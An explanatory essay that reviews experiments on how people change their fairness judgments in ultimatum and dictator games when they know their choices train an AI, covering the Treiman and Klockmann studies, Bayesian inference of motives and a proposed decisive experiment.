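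The researchers recruited 23 donors, volunteers, staff members and representatives of recipient organizations, of whom 15 completed every individual session. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also set the weights themselves, and later chose which of the two models represented them better.

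The models then voted on each donation. Every model ranked all the possible recipients, and each recipient got points according to its place. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, A has two and C has one. Dispatchers got the resulting list as a recommendation, with an explanation of the scores.

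When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it spread food more equitably than the human dispatchers had without making delivery less efficient. Participants also trusted it and thought it was fair. But the people who ate the food had no vote because the researchers had no contact details for them, and staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. Almost all the participants were white.

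WeBuildAI also fits the measurement view less well than the kidney project does. Lee and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons partly because they help people develop and refine their beliefs, and participants who changed their minds after setting their own weights could answer a new set. The researchers concluded that the way people built their models may have influenced the resulting beliefs. Some participants were probably working out a policy as they went along, which suits designing a rule better than measuring opinions people already hold.

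*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) returns to the kidney question as a problem of aligning AI with humans, and considers indecision alongside moral values. Indecision is easy to lose in data like Freedman and colleagues' 8,092 choices, where a choice counts the same whether the person was torn or sure.

### Working out motives from choices

The scores and votes in these systems summarize which options people prefer. Knowing why people prefer them helps in applying their ideas of fairness to situations they have never faced. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people infer these reasons by watching others play dictator games.

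In their first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters choose between pairs of payoffs and then predicted what each would do next. The characters had fixed motives, which the researchers called utilitarian, selfish, competitive and masochistic. A single choice rarely identified a character's motive. For example, if a character takes an option that gives it four more points and the other player two more, an observer can rule out only the masochist, because the other three would all make that choice.

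If the character then takes two extra points for itself in a way that makes the other player lose four, it isn't the utilitarian. To tell the competitive character from the selfish one, the observer needs an unusual choice, such as a chance to give up two points so that the other player loses four, which the competitive character takes and the selfish one does not.

People are less consistent than these characters, so an observer can rarely rule anything out completely. Stanley and colleagues therefore model the process with Bayes' rule:

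P(motives | choice) ∝ P(choice | motives) · P(motives)

The observer starts with a probability for each set of motives a person might have. After seeing the person make a choice, she multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with those motives would make that choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are her new beliefs, and she starts from them when she sees the next choice.

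In the second experiment, 73 students played with one another and took turns choosing and predicting. The Bayesian model described their predictions better than models without Bayesian updating and models that sorted people into fixed types. The estimates suggested that players valued their own points about three times as much as someone else's. The students were undergraduates playing for course credit, so this figure may not hold for real money, but the experiments show how an observer can learn about motives from choices alone.

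However, the method can only find motives that the observer has thought to include. Players in the second experiment could recognize one another and see how likely they were to meet again, but the model had no term for returning favours from one game to the next. So a player who gave up points in the hope of a later favour could have looked like an altruist.

AI training can mislead an observer in the same way. In the invented example from earlier, people accept a $3 offer 75% of the time in the ordinary game and 40% of the time when their answers train an AI. An observer who has never heard of the training effect assumes that a woman is either lenient, with a 75% acceptance rate, or strict, with a 40% rate. In fact she is lenient but is training an AI, and she accepts four of ten offers. If the observer began with even odds, he now thinks it about 15 times as likely that she is strict. After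 twenty offers in the same proportions, the odds are about 239 to 1, so watching longer has made him more confident in the wrong answer.

### Errors that do not average out

What happens to this observer can happen to a whole dataset. If everyone knows that an AI is learning, and this pushes their answers in a common direction, each answer has three parts:

answer = norm + shared shift + individual error

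Averaging shrinks only the random error. Suppose the group's normal threshold is $2.70 and training raises everyone's threshold by 50 cents. With the same scatter as before, 10,000 answers give an average of about $3.20, with a 95% margin of about 3 cents either way. That margin covers only the random error, so it doesn't reflect the 50-cent gap between the average and the true norm.

People's answers can shift in the same direction for reasons unrelated to AI. Freedman and colleagues gave all 100 people in their first survey age as an example of a fact that a policy might consider, and 80 of them then said that age ought to count. The researchers acknowledge that the example probably biased the answers, though they expected the effect to be small because people had often mentioned age in informal trials too. Lee and colleagues left out the addresses and types of recipient organizations because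 these could hint at clients' race, gender or age and so bias the answers.

It is harder to keep people from knowing that they are training a machine, since developers often have to tell people what their deliberate feedback is for. A repeat visit three months later, like the one in Zurich, wouldn't expose the problem, because people who still knew that an AI was learning might shift their answers by the same amount again, and the results would look stable.

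A defender of the view could argue that rankings matter more than exact scores. Errors in the kidney scores could make little difference as long as the patients stayed in the right order, and a modest shared shift might leave most rankings unchanged. That is probably right for clear-cut cases, such as an even split compared with an offer of nothing. The argument is much weaker for the $3 offer, where people are already divided and a shared shift can put rejecting ahead of accepting, as in the invented example.

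## The view that people teach AI a stricter fairness than they practise

When everyone's answers shift in the same direction, the shift may be deliberate. On this view, people who know that an AI is learning from them set it a stricter example than their usual behaviour, without changing the norm they live by.

*As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* (2024), a local newspaper report reprinted in Government Technology, includes a driving example from Lauren Treiman, who led the main experiments on this question at Washington University in St. Louis. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully. But St. Louis drivers often run short yellow lights, and a car that had learned only perfect driving could be more dangerous among them. Treiman herself swipes quickly past certain social media videos to train the algorithm to show her fewer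 like them.

People can also teach a system to behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately trained it to be racist and antisemitic. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay as a sign that people change their behaviour to suit what they want a system to learn. Their 2023 experiments tested whether people would do so to teach a system fairness, at their own expense.

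### Twenty-four offers and a picture of a webcam

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as the responder, with $10 to divide in every round. An AI made half of the offers, and a participant from a separate experiment made the other half. The offers ran from $1 to $6, and each kind of proposer offered each amount twice.

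Each round began with an icon, shown for two seconds, indicating whether the proposer was a human or an AI. The offer then appeared, and after two seconds the participant could take as long as they liked to accept or reject it. People in the training group also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and the webcam stayed in the corner while they viewed the offer. The control group saw no webcam and read nothing about training.

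At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it. Everyone also heard about a follow-up session in which the bonus would rise to 15%. The training group expected that session to be against the AI they had trained.

For the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people and excluded four who had refreshed the page and been reassigned to the other group, leaving 110 trainers and 103 controls. They counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. Trainers accepted fewer unfair offers than controls did, but the groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted fair ones.

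Self-interest alone could explain this result, since an AI that learned to make better offers would earn its trainers more money later. The second experiment therefore added a group who read that the AI they were training would meet other participants instead of them. Three of the 339 recruits were excluded, leaving 336, but the reported groups total 335 (127 people training for themselves, 107 training for others and 101 controls).

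The table compares each group of trainers with the controls in the same experiment. The value t is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error, and p is the chance of a difference at least that large if training had no effect. The gap is roughly how many standard deviations lower the trainers' acceptance rate was than the controls', calculated here from t and the group sizes.

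| Trainers | Unfair offers ($1–$3) | Fair offers ($4–$6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, will meet the AI | t = 2.62, p = 0.01, gap 0.36 | t = −0.55, p = 0.58, gap −0.08 |
| Experiment 2, will meet the AI | t = 4.67, p < 0.001, gap 0.62 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001, gap 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, others will meet the AI | t = 4.99, p < 0.001, gap 0.69 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04, gap 0.29 |

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can attribute these differences to what the trainers read and saw. The effect on unfair offers was larger in the second experiment, but with samples of this size, it could have been larger by chance.

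People who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves (p = 0.69), which self-interest alone can't explain. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so self-interest could have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

In the second experiment, trainers accepted fair offers less often than controls did, and the difference seems to come from the $4 offers. There was no such difference at $5 or $6. A $4 offer counts as fair in this design, but it leaves the proposer with $2 more than the responder, and some trainers may have been holding out for an even split.

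Whether a human or an AI proposed the split made little difference. The overall comparison was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.18 in the first and p = 0.91 in the second), although another analysis of the first came close to the usual cut-off, at p = 0.051. Most of the earlier studies that Treiman and colleagues review found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a machine than from a person, but one found the reverse. The researchers suggest that their human proposers, shown only as anonymous outlines on a screen, may have been too abstract to make anyone angry. The result fits the findings of Dvorak and colleagues, who saw only a tiny difference in thresholds between offers from humans and from ChatGPT.

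This also fits the idea that trainers were teaching the AI. The reminder about training appeared in every round, and refusals of human and AI offers would go into the same training data, so a trainer had as much reason to reject $3 from a human as from an AI.

### Five experiments or seven

Treiman and colleagues (2024) report five experiments with the same game. In the first session of each, people changed their choices to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit themselves. WashU's announcement, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), gives roughly 200 to 300 participants per experiment, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 in total.

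Adding the two experiments from 2023 would make seven, but that may count some people twice. The first two studies described in the newspaper report have the same designs as the 2023 experiments, first with trainers who expected to meet the AI and then with trainers who didn't. The 2023 paper also mentions a follow-up session without giving its results, and the 2024 paper reports follow-up sessions in which former trainers kept their stricter behaviour after the training had stopped. The researchers may well have published the first sessions in 2023 and then used them again with the follow-ups. This doesn't prove that the data are the same, but counting five experiments is safer than counting seven.

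At least two of the designs go beyond the 2023 paper. One removed the webcam. This check was necessary because the 2023 trainers had looked at a picture of a camera in every round, and Chowdhury and colleagues reported in their review that responders reject more unfair offers when they think others will be watching. Government Technology quotes Chien-Ju Ho, one of the researchers, as saying that people still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the picture can't be the whole explanation. Trainers might still have felt watched, though, because they knew a system was recording their choices.

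In the other design, trainers learned that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI. The results were "remarkably similar", according to an article by TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project. The article presents this version as part of the 2023 paper, but that paper contains only the two experiments described above, so this version probably belongs to the later set. The similar results count against the teaching view, because teaching the AI to be fair would do the least good when nobody in the study would meet it.

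### A rejection as a lesson

In the ordinary game, a rejection applies only to the current offer, but in training it may also affect the offers that an AI later makes to other people. That effect depends on how the AI learns, which the 2023 participants had to guess.

An AI proposer could learn how often people accept each offer and then make the one that earns it the most on average. In an invented example, people in the ordinary game accept $3 three times in four, $4 nine times in ten and $5 always. The AI would earn an average of $5.25 (0.75 × $7) by offering $3, $5.40 (0.9 × $6) by offering $4 and $5.00 by offering $5, so it would offer $4.

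If trainers accepted $3 only 40% of the time but treated the other offers as before, a $3 offer would earn the AI just $2.80. The AI was never going to make that offer, so it would still offer $4, and the trainers would give up money without changing its behaviour. To get an even split, they would have to accept $4 less than five times in six, because only then would offering $4 earn the AI less than $5. The extra rejections of $4 in the second experiment could therefore affect this kind of AI more than all the rejections of lower offers.

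AIs with different goals would learn different things from the same answers. Treiman and colleagues note that their participants could have imagined that the AI was learning to maximize its own earnings, minimize the participants' earnings or make fair offers. They expect that people would become more punitive if they knew the AI was learning to maximize its own earnings.

Few people are likely to do sums like these during a six-minute experiment. They may simply feel that refusing a bad offer sends the right message, and this feeling can be added to the responder's calculation from Fehr and Schmidt's theory. There, accepting y dollars out of $10 (with y below 5) is worth y − a(10 − 2y), where a is her dislike of being behind, and rejecting is worth nothing. Let T be the value she places on the lesson, measured in the same dollars as the offer. Rejecting is now worth T, so she rejects if

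T > y − a(10 − 2y)

Suppose a is 0.5 for the woman with the $3 offer. Accepting is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4, or 1, so in the ordinary game she takes the money. If she is training an AI and T is 1.2, rejecting is worth more than accepting, so she refuses. She would still accept $4, which is worth 4 − 0.5 × 2, or 3. Her acceptance threshold rises from $2.50 to (10a + T)/(1 + 2a), or $3.10, although her dislike of being behind has not changed.

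A researcher who leaves out T will misread her choices. He will infer from her refusal of $3 that a is above 0.75, and from her acceptance of $4 that it is no more than 2. Her true value of 0.5 is below that range, so he would wrongly predict that she will refuse $3 from a stranger when no AI is learning.

Collecting more of her answers to offers out of $10 may not correct the mistake. The model so far gives every rejection the same value as a lesson, but it seems more natural that refusing $1 should teach more than refusing $4, and that refusing an even split should teach nothing about fairness. Suppose, then, that the value of the lesson grows with the gap between the two shares, so that T = t(10 − 2y). She rejects if

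(a + t)(10 − 2y) > y

This condition depends only on the sum of a and t. If a is 0.5 and t is 0.3, the lesson in a $3 rejection is again worth 1.2 to her, but she makes the same choices as a woman who doesn't care about teaching and has an a of 0.8. An observer therefore can't distinguish the two women by their responses to any series of offers from $1 to $5.

A control group helps because it shows how people behave when they have nothing to teach. If the average a is 0.5 among controls and seems to be 0.8 among trainers, the extra 0.3 could be t. But it could equally be a real increase in a, if being asked to train an AI makes people more averse to unequal splits. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that the training effect exists than that teaching causes it.

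If T came from the benefit of teaching the AI, it should have been large when the trainer would meet the AI, perhaps smaller when only others would, and close to zero when nobody would. Instead, the results looked much the same in all three cases. Treiman and colleagues had raised the possibility that people train an AI fairly for strangers because they expect strangers to return the favour, but the result when nobody would meet the AI counts against that too.

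A defender of the teaching view could reply that people care how machines behave even when no one benefits. People may also not have believed that the AI they trained would go unused. Both replies are plausible, but they make T harder to identify, because a value that doesn't depend on what the training achieves is hard to distinguish from a simple dislike of accepting unfair offers while a machine is learning.

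Wouter Kool, the third researcher, has similar doubts. WashU reports that the team did not ask participants about their motives, and that Kool thinks the experiment may only have brought out an existing dislike of unfair splits. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said. A later section covers the experiments Treiman and colleagues designed to separate intuition from deliberation.

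### What the trainers gave up

The title of the 2023 paper says that humans "forgo reward", and the paper describes trainers as willing to bear a personal cost. The cost they bore was very small.

Of the 24 offers, 12 were unfair, with four each of $1, $2 and $3. They add up to $24. A participant who rejected all 12 gave up those $24 on the screen, but the computer paid out only one round in 24, and only 5% of that round. Her expected loss was therefore

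$24 × 1/24 × 0.05 = $0.05

or 5 cents. The most she could lose was 15 cents, if the computer happened to pick a $3 offer that she had refused, and the chance of that was one in six. Half the time it would pick one of the fair offers, and rejecting the unfair ones would cost her nothing.

Someone who refused every unfair offer could expect to lose 5 cents, which is a large part of the bonus but small compared with the basic pay. All 24 offers add up to $84, so someone who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and 5 cents is 29% of that. But participants also earned a basic rate of $8.50 an hour, or about 85 cents for the six minutes, and 5 cents is only about 6% of that.

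Even this overstates what training cost, because controls also rejected some unfair offers, and only the additional rejections are due to training. If training led someone to refuse one more offer each of $1, $2 and $3, she would give up $6 in the game and an expected 1.25 cents in actual pay. WashU announced that fairness cost players "a few bucks", which is true of the sums in the game, but under the 2023 bonus rule the players lost cents.

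People who expected to meet the AI again could even have made money overall by rejecting offers. The follow-up paid 15%, so if their training raised the AI's offer in the paid round by a dollar, they would earn 15 cents more by accepting it. The rejections were more clearly a cost for people who were training the AI for others.

On the teaching view, a lesson had to be worth very little for someone to refuse an offer, because the sums were tiny. Each dollar on the screen was worth about a fifth of a cent in expectation, so the T of 1.2 that made the woman refuse $3 comes to about a quarter of a cent. Someone might well pay that to make a point without being deeply committed to making machines fair.

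Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards may have been too small to tempt people to put their own gain first. They give the maximum reward as 15 cents, which is 5% of the largest unfair offer (a $6 offer would have paid 30 cents). They propose raising the stakes to find the point at which personal reward outweighs training the AI.

That experiment could also help separate a from T. Suppose the researchers paid every round in full, so that a dollar on the screen was worth a real dollar, 480 times as much as before. Nobody would then give up $3 for a lesson still worth a quarter of a cent, so the difference between trainers and controls should almost disappear. If training had instead raised a, the difference should remain, because in Fehr and Schmidt's formula a higher stake multiplies the money and the dislike of being behind by the same factor.

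Real responders don't follow the formula exactly. They reject fewer low offers when the sums are large, as the villagers in Northeast India did, so the researchers would need a control group at each level of stakes. Trainers might also value a lesson more when the AI will divide larger sums. A training effect that persisted at high stakes would therefore be consistent with both explanations, but if the effect disappeared, that would suggest that people teach fairness mainly when it costs them little.

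### Who reads the notice

The screen told the 2023 trainers in every round that an AI was learning, but most people who supply training data get at most a notice and a consent button. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied those conditions in *Opting In?*. In the first of two ultimatum game experiments, they varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

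Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, people spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and their behaviour changed about as much.

These results give the teaching view some support. Only participants who had learned what their answers were for became stricter, as one would expect if they were trying to teach the AI. If the mere mention of AI were enough, everyone who opted in should have changed. However, participants chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. An experiment that randomly assigned people to read it would give clearer evidence.

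The finding also suggests that the training effect could be much smaller in everyday data than in the laboratory. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 75% of people accept $3 in the ordinary game and 40% of those who understand the training do. If one person in five reads the notice, overall acceptance is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 40%, or 68%. This 7-point drop is harder to notice than a 35-point one, and it comes entirely from a large change in the minority who are answering for the machine, while most people are still answering for themselves.

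Treiman, Ho and Kool also ran the 2023 and 2024 experiments, so the new study extends their work but does not independently test it. In mid-2026, the CDM Lab, Kool's group at Washington University, still listed the paper as submitted. No other team seems to have published a direct replication of the ultimatum-game effect by October 2026. The group has found the effect repeatedly, using the same game and similar instructions. A replication by another laboratory with larger payments would add more than another variation from this one.

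Treiman and colleagues (2023) say they can generalize their findings only to situations that resemble the ultimatum game. In that game, almost everyone can see which offers are unfair, so trainers are likely to agree on what to teach. When deciding who should get a kidney, one trainer may favour the patient who has waited longest and another the youngest, so they would teach the machine different kinds of fairness.

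The researchers suggest the dictator game as one option for future research. A trainer can't reject an offer in this game, so if she makes the split herself, she can teach an AI to be generous only by giving away some of her own money.

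## The view that fairness in training depends on the trainer's own stake

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an experiment in which students at Goethe University Frankfurt trained an algorithm in the summer of 2020 by playing as dictators. Learning that their choices would also affect strangers in a later session did not make them more generous. They gave more when they would share in a later pair's earnings without knowing which side of the split they would be on. On this view, how people train a machine depends on how its decisions might later affect them.

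### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

The 322 students took part online in pairs, which gave the researchers 161 dictators. Everyone first completed five dull tasks, finding a sequence of digits in a block of zeros and ones, and earned 1,200 points worth one euro cent each. Both members of a pair did the same work, so a dictator could not justify taking a larger share by saying she had done more.

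The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points with her partner. In one game, she could take 890 points and leave him 140, or take 850 and leave him 520, so giving up 40 cents would get him another €3.80. In another, she had to give up 360 points to raise his payment by 120. She got more than her partner under both options in ten of the games and less under both in another ten. In the remaining ten, her choice determined which of them got more.

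Klockmann and colleagues call the option that pays the dictator at least as much as the other option "selfish", but the label doesn't suit every game. In six games this option paid both players more, and in three it made no difference to the partner. In another three it left the partner worse off without benefiting the dictator. In the remaining 18 it paid the dictator more and her partner less, so those games are the best place to look for selfishness.

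After the dictator's 30 choices, a program made a 31st choice between two new splits. The program was a random forest of ten decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple tests on the amounts, built from a random part of the dictator's choices, and the program picks the option that most trees predict she would have chosen. When the researchers trained the program on 24 of each dictator's choices, it predicted about 82% of the other six correctly. Always guessing the selfish option would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

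The students knew all this before they started and had to answer questions about it correctly to continue. The researchers paid them for one of the dictator's 30 choices, drawn at random, and for the program's choice. The program's one choice therefore counted as much toward their pay as all 30 of the dictator's choices combined.

Generosity cost more in this experiment than in the ultimatum experiments. A dictator who chose the generous option in all 18 conflict games could expect to lose €1.12 from the random draw, and another €1.60 if the program learned to do the same. Average earnings were €13.17.

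### Who the program would decide for

Each dictator took part in one of five versions of the experiment. In the Baseline version, the program decided only for her own pair. In the Externality version, it also decided for a pair in a later session, based half on her data and half on the later dictator's, but that pair's outcome did not affect her pay.

In the Offspring version, the original dictator also received half of what the program gave the dictator in a later pair, and her partner received half of what it gave the partner in that pair. A dictator who taught the program to be selfish could therefore profit both from her own choices and from the program's.

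In the Offspring Switch version, a coin toss decided whether the dictator's extra payment would follow the later dictator or the later partner. In the Switch version, which had no later pair, the dictator and her own partner had a 50% chance of swapping what the program gave them.

The last column of the results table covers the 20 games in which one split was more equal than the other, and combines two figures that the researchers report separately.

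| Version | Dictators | Selfish option, all 30 games | Selfish option, 18 conflict games | Larger total, 15 games where the other option offered it | More equal split, 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 51.4% | 61.0% |
| Externality | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 50.4% | 59.6% |
| Offspring | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 43.6% | 62.3% |
| Switch | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 61.7% | 64.4% |
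| Offspring Switch | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% | 73.1% | 61.0% |

Klockmann and colleagues had predicted that dictators would, if anything, be less selfish in Externality than in Baseline, and more selfish in Offspring than in Externality. They found no reliable difference among the three. This is only weak evidence that strangers don't matter to dictators, because the groups were small. For the conflict games, the 95% interval for the difference between Externality and Baseline runs from about 10 points less selfish to 15 points more, so a moderate wish to protect the later pair could easily have gone undetected.

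The coin toss made dictators less selfish. They chose the selfish option in 48.4% of conflict games in the Offspring Switch version, compared with 73.0% in the Offspring version (p < 0.001), and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Uncertainty without a later pair had a weaker effect. Switch dictators were about 8 points less selfish than Baseline dictators in the conflict games, which could be chance (p = 0.18).

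The last column of the table shows that dictators in the Offspring Switch version picked the more equal split about as often as those in the Baseline and Offspring versions, although the researchers describe the change as a rise in egalitarian choices. They were more willing to share when this narrowed the gap, but they were also more willing to give to a partner who already had more. For example, a dictator could take 350 points and leave 680, or take 310 and leave 1,060. The second split is less equal, but she gives up only 40 points and her partner gains 380. The share of choices that favoured the larger total rose from 43.6% in the Offspring version to 73.1% in the Offspring Switch version, so these dictators taught the program to be generous and efficient rather than to prefer equal splits.

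### Could it just be the money?

A dictator who might later receive her partner's side of the split has a selfish reason to make that side bigger. Klockmann and colleagues argue that this reason is too weak to explain what they saw. Their argument uses a model in which w is the weight a dictator puts on her partner's money:

U = (1 − w) · own money + w · partner's money

A dictator with a w of 0 cares only about her own money, and one with a w of 0.5 cares equally about her own and the other person's. The researchers estimated w separately for splits that gave her less than the other person and splits that gave her more.

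Suppose that a dictator cares only about money, and that an option gives her D and her partner R. In the Offspring Switch version, she counts D once for her own choice and once for the program's choice in her pair. She also gets half of a payment that is equally likely to be D or R. In total, the option is worth

D + D + ½ · (½D + ½R) = 2.25D + 0.25R

Dividing by 2.5 gives 0.9D + 0.1R, so she would act as if her w were 0.1. In the Offspring version, where she always stays on the dictator's side, she would act as if it were 0. Self-interest alone should therefore make w 0.1 lower in the Offspring version.

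Both estimates rose by more than the 0.1 that self-interest could explain. For splits that left the dictator behind, w rose from −0.04 to 0.25, and for splits that left her ahead, it rose from 0.34 to 0.51. Only the first rise is clearly too big for self-interest, since it exceeds 0.1 by 0.19, or about two and a half standard errors. The second exceeds 0.1 by 0.06, or about one standard error, and could be noise.

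The dictator supplied only half the data for the later pair's program and so had less control over that payment than the formula assumes. The calculation therefore probably overstates the selfish reason, which helps the researchers' case.

A comparison with the Switch version also suggests that people cared about the later pair for its own sake. In the Switch version, a dictator gets D from her own choice and then has an equal chance of getting D or R from the program, so her expected payoff is 1.5D + 0.5R, which gives a w of 0.25. If only money mattered, dictators should have been more selfish in the Offspring Switch version, where w would be only 0.1. Instead they were less selfish, choosing the selfish option in 48.4% of conflict games compared with 58.2% (p = 0.039). This is the strongest evidence in the study for such concern, but it is fragile, since after correction for multiple comparisons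 the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

Alternatively, pessimistic dictators may have exaggerated the chance of a swap or dwelt on what they might lose. The researchers didn't ask what the students expected, so they can't rule this out. They think it less likely because a dictator who was behind under both options would gain from a swap.

### A thin veil of ignorance

Klockmann and colleagues prefer an explanation that draws on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Such people can't favour their own position, so they have to consider everyone's. Similarly, a dictator who doesn't know whose payment she will share has a reason to look at the split from both sides.

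Dictators spent longer on each choice in the Offspring Switch version than in the Offspring version, about 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9. They may have been weighing up two positions or working out a more complicated payment.

The comparison with Rawls is loose in two respects. First, the dictators' veil was very thin, since each knew her position for every payment except the last one, and 90% of her expected money still depended on the dictator's side. Second, Rawls argued that people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off, but many of these dictators gave up money when they were the poorer of the two. Their choices look more like an attempt to get the largest total, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people behind a veil of ignorance made more utilitarian choices.

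The researchers also suggest that people may train machines more selfishly in societies where they expect to keep their position. That is possible, but it is a large extrapolation from 161 students in one city.

### When many people train the same machine

These dictators had unusual influence because each was the only source of data for the program that decided for her own pair, whereas a commercial system may learn from thousands of people. A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), tested what happens when each person's data count for less. The title's term "pivotality" comes from "pivotal", which describes a person on whom the outcome depends.

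The students again earned points, played the same 30 games and trained the same kind of program. The table shows the four versions and the researchers' names for them.

| Version | Dictators | Her share of the training data | Who the program decides for | Selfish option, 18 conflict games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 100% | Her own pair | 66.0% |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 100% | Another pair | 68.5% |
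| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 50% | Her own pair and an earlier one | 80.1% |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 1% | Her own pair | 80.3% |

Dictators who shared the training with one other person, or with 99 others, were about 14 points more selfish than those who trained the program alone (p = 0.010 and p = 0.019).

There are two plausible reasons for this. A dictator with 1% of the data may feel less responsible for what the program does, much as a bystander may feel less need to help when others are present. Her choices also have almost no effect on what the program will pay her, so she may take more now to make up for it. In the Full Pivotality-Others version, included to separate these explanations, dictators had no influence over their own later pay but full responsibility for someone else's. They behaved much like those who trained the program for themselves (p = 0.69), which suggests that the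 reason is responsibility rather than money.

The effect of dilution may be smaller than it looks. About half of the students in the two diluted versions studied economics, compared with a third in the Full Pivotality version, and economics students chose the selfish option more often. When Klockmann and colleagues adjusted for this and for age, sex and semester, the gap across all 30 games shrank from 8.9 to 6.5 points for No Pivotality and from 7.0 to 5.9 for Shared Pivotality. Both adjusted gaps were significant only at the 10% level. The 34 Full Pivotality dictators also served as the Baseline group in the main study, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence. If those 34 were unusually generous, the comparison would overstate the effect of dilution, though the similar result from the 30 dictators in the Full Pivotality-Others version makes that less likely.

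The researchers also asked dictators in the other three versions to guess what a program trained on other people's choices would do in three games. Dictators who expected it to choose more selfishly were more selfish themselves. This link was clear when the dictator had at least half the responsibility for someone's pay, but weaker and not significant when she had 1%. The researchers conclude that people who aren't pivotal don't need to think badly of others to excuse their own selfishness. However, the difference in strength between the groups could be due to chance, and the link itself may exist because selfish people assume that others are like them.

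The results complicate the case for developers averaging many people's answers, because adding people changed how each person chose. A bigger dataset would then give a more precise estimate of how people behave when they feel their answers hardly count.

The change could alter what a machine does. In the 15 games where the generous option had the larger total payoff, dictators who trained the program alone chose the selfish option 48.6% of the time, while those who supplied 1% of the data chose it 63.9% of the time. In such games, a machine that copied the majority would choose almost evenly between the two options if it learned from the first group, but would lean towards selfishness if it learned from the second.

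The effect of having thousands of trainers is less certain. Almost all of the change came from adding one other person, and going from two trainers to 100 made no detectable difference. If that pattern holds, people in a group of thousands would be about as selfish as people in a pair. But nobody in the study trained a program with more than 99 others, and all the participants had just read exactly how much their data would count, which people who supply data in everyday life seldom know.

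The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), reaches the same conclusion about responsibility and adds that the resulting models favour selfish decisions. The working paper recommends reminding people that their individual choices matter and building explicit rules into the algorithms.

### Why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree

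Treiman and colleagues found that responders gave up money to train an AI that would only interact with strangers. The students in Frankfurt seemed not to care that their data would affect strangers. These results may not conflict, because the experiments had little in common besides a learning machine.

| | Ultimatum experiments (2023) | Dictator experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's role | Answers offers | Makes the split |
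| The costly choice | Refusing money, so that both get nothing | Giving money to the other player |
| What the machine learns | Left to the trainer to guess | To predict the trainer's next choice |
| Reminders of training | In every round | In the instructions and the questions about them |
| Expected cost of always making the costly choice | About 5 cents | €1.12, or €2.72 if the program copies it |
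| Comparison group | Knew of no training | Also trained an algorithm |

Dictators in the Baseline version knew that a program would learn from them, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen if they hadn't known. Suppose that they would have chosen the selfish option in 80% of conflict games if nobody had mentioned an algorithm, and that knowing that they were training one lowered this to 66%. The Externality dictators also knew that they were training one, so their choices would have changed by the same amount, and comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal it. The Frankfurt experiments therefore can't measure this effect, and Klockmann and colleagues say in the companion study that they are not investigating it.

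Other research doesn't fill this gap. Baseline dictators put a positive weight on their partner's money even when the partner was richer, which the researchers consider unusual. But the average student in the Zurich experiment by Bruhin and colleagues did the same with no algorithm involved, so this isn't a sign that training had made the Frankfurt students kinder.

Both teams ran one nearly identical comparison, between people who trained a machine for themselves and people who trained it for others, and neither found a reliable difference.

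A trainer's self-interest depends on her role, however. A responder who will meet the AI has reasons of both self-interest and fairness to refuse a $3 offer. A dictator who wants more money should teach the AI to keep it, so her self-interest conflicts with fairness.

People may train machines to favour whoever is in their own position, which would fit both sets of results. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that dictators who trained the program for another pair may have felt some sense of belonging with the other dictator. Responders may likewise have sided with future responders. This favouritism looks fair when the trainers are being offered a share and selfish when they hold the money. Not knowing which position they will be in would remove the reason to take sides. Neither team set out to test this explanation, so it is only a guess.

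### An experiment that could decide

One experiment could separate the effect of teaching a machine from the effect of having a stake in it. It would randomly assign participants to four groups and use the 30 dictator games and a later pair whose payments the dictator shares.

In two of the groups, an algorithm would learn from the dictator's choices and then choose for the later pair. In the other two, nobody would mention AI, and the computer would pick one of the dictator's choices at random and apply it to the later pair. The dictator's choices would have similar financial consequences in both conditions. Within each condition, one group would share the later dictator's payment for certain, and the other would toss a coin to decide whether to share the later dictator's payment or the recipient's.

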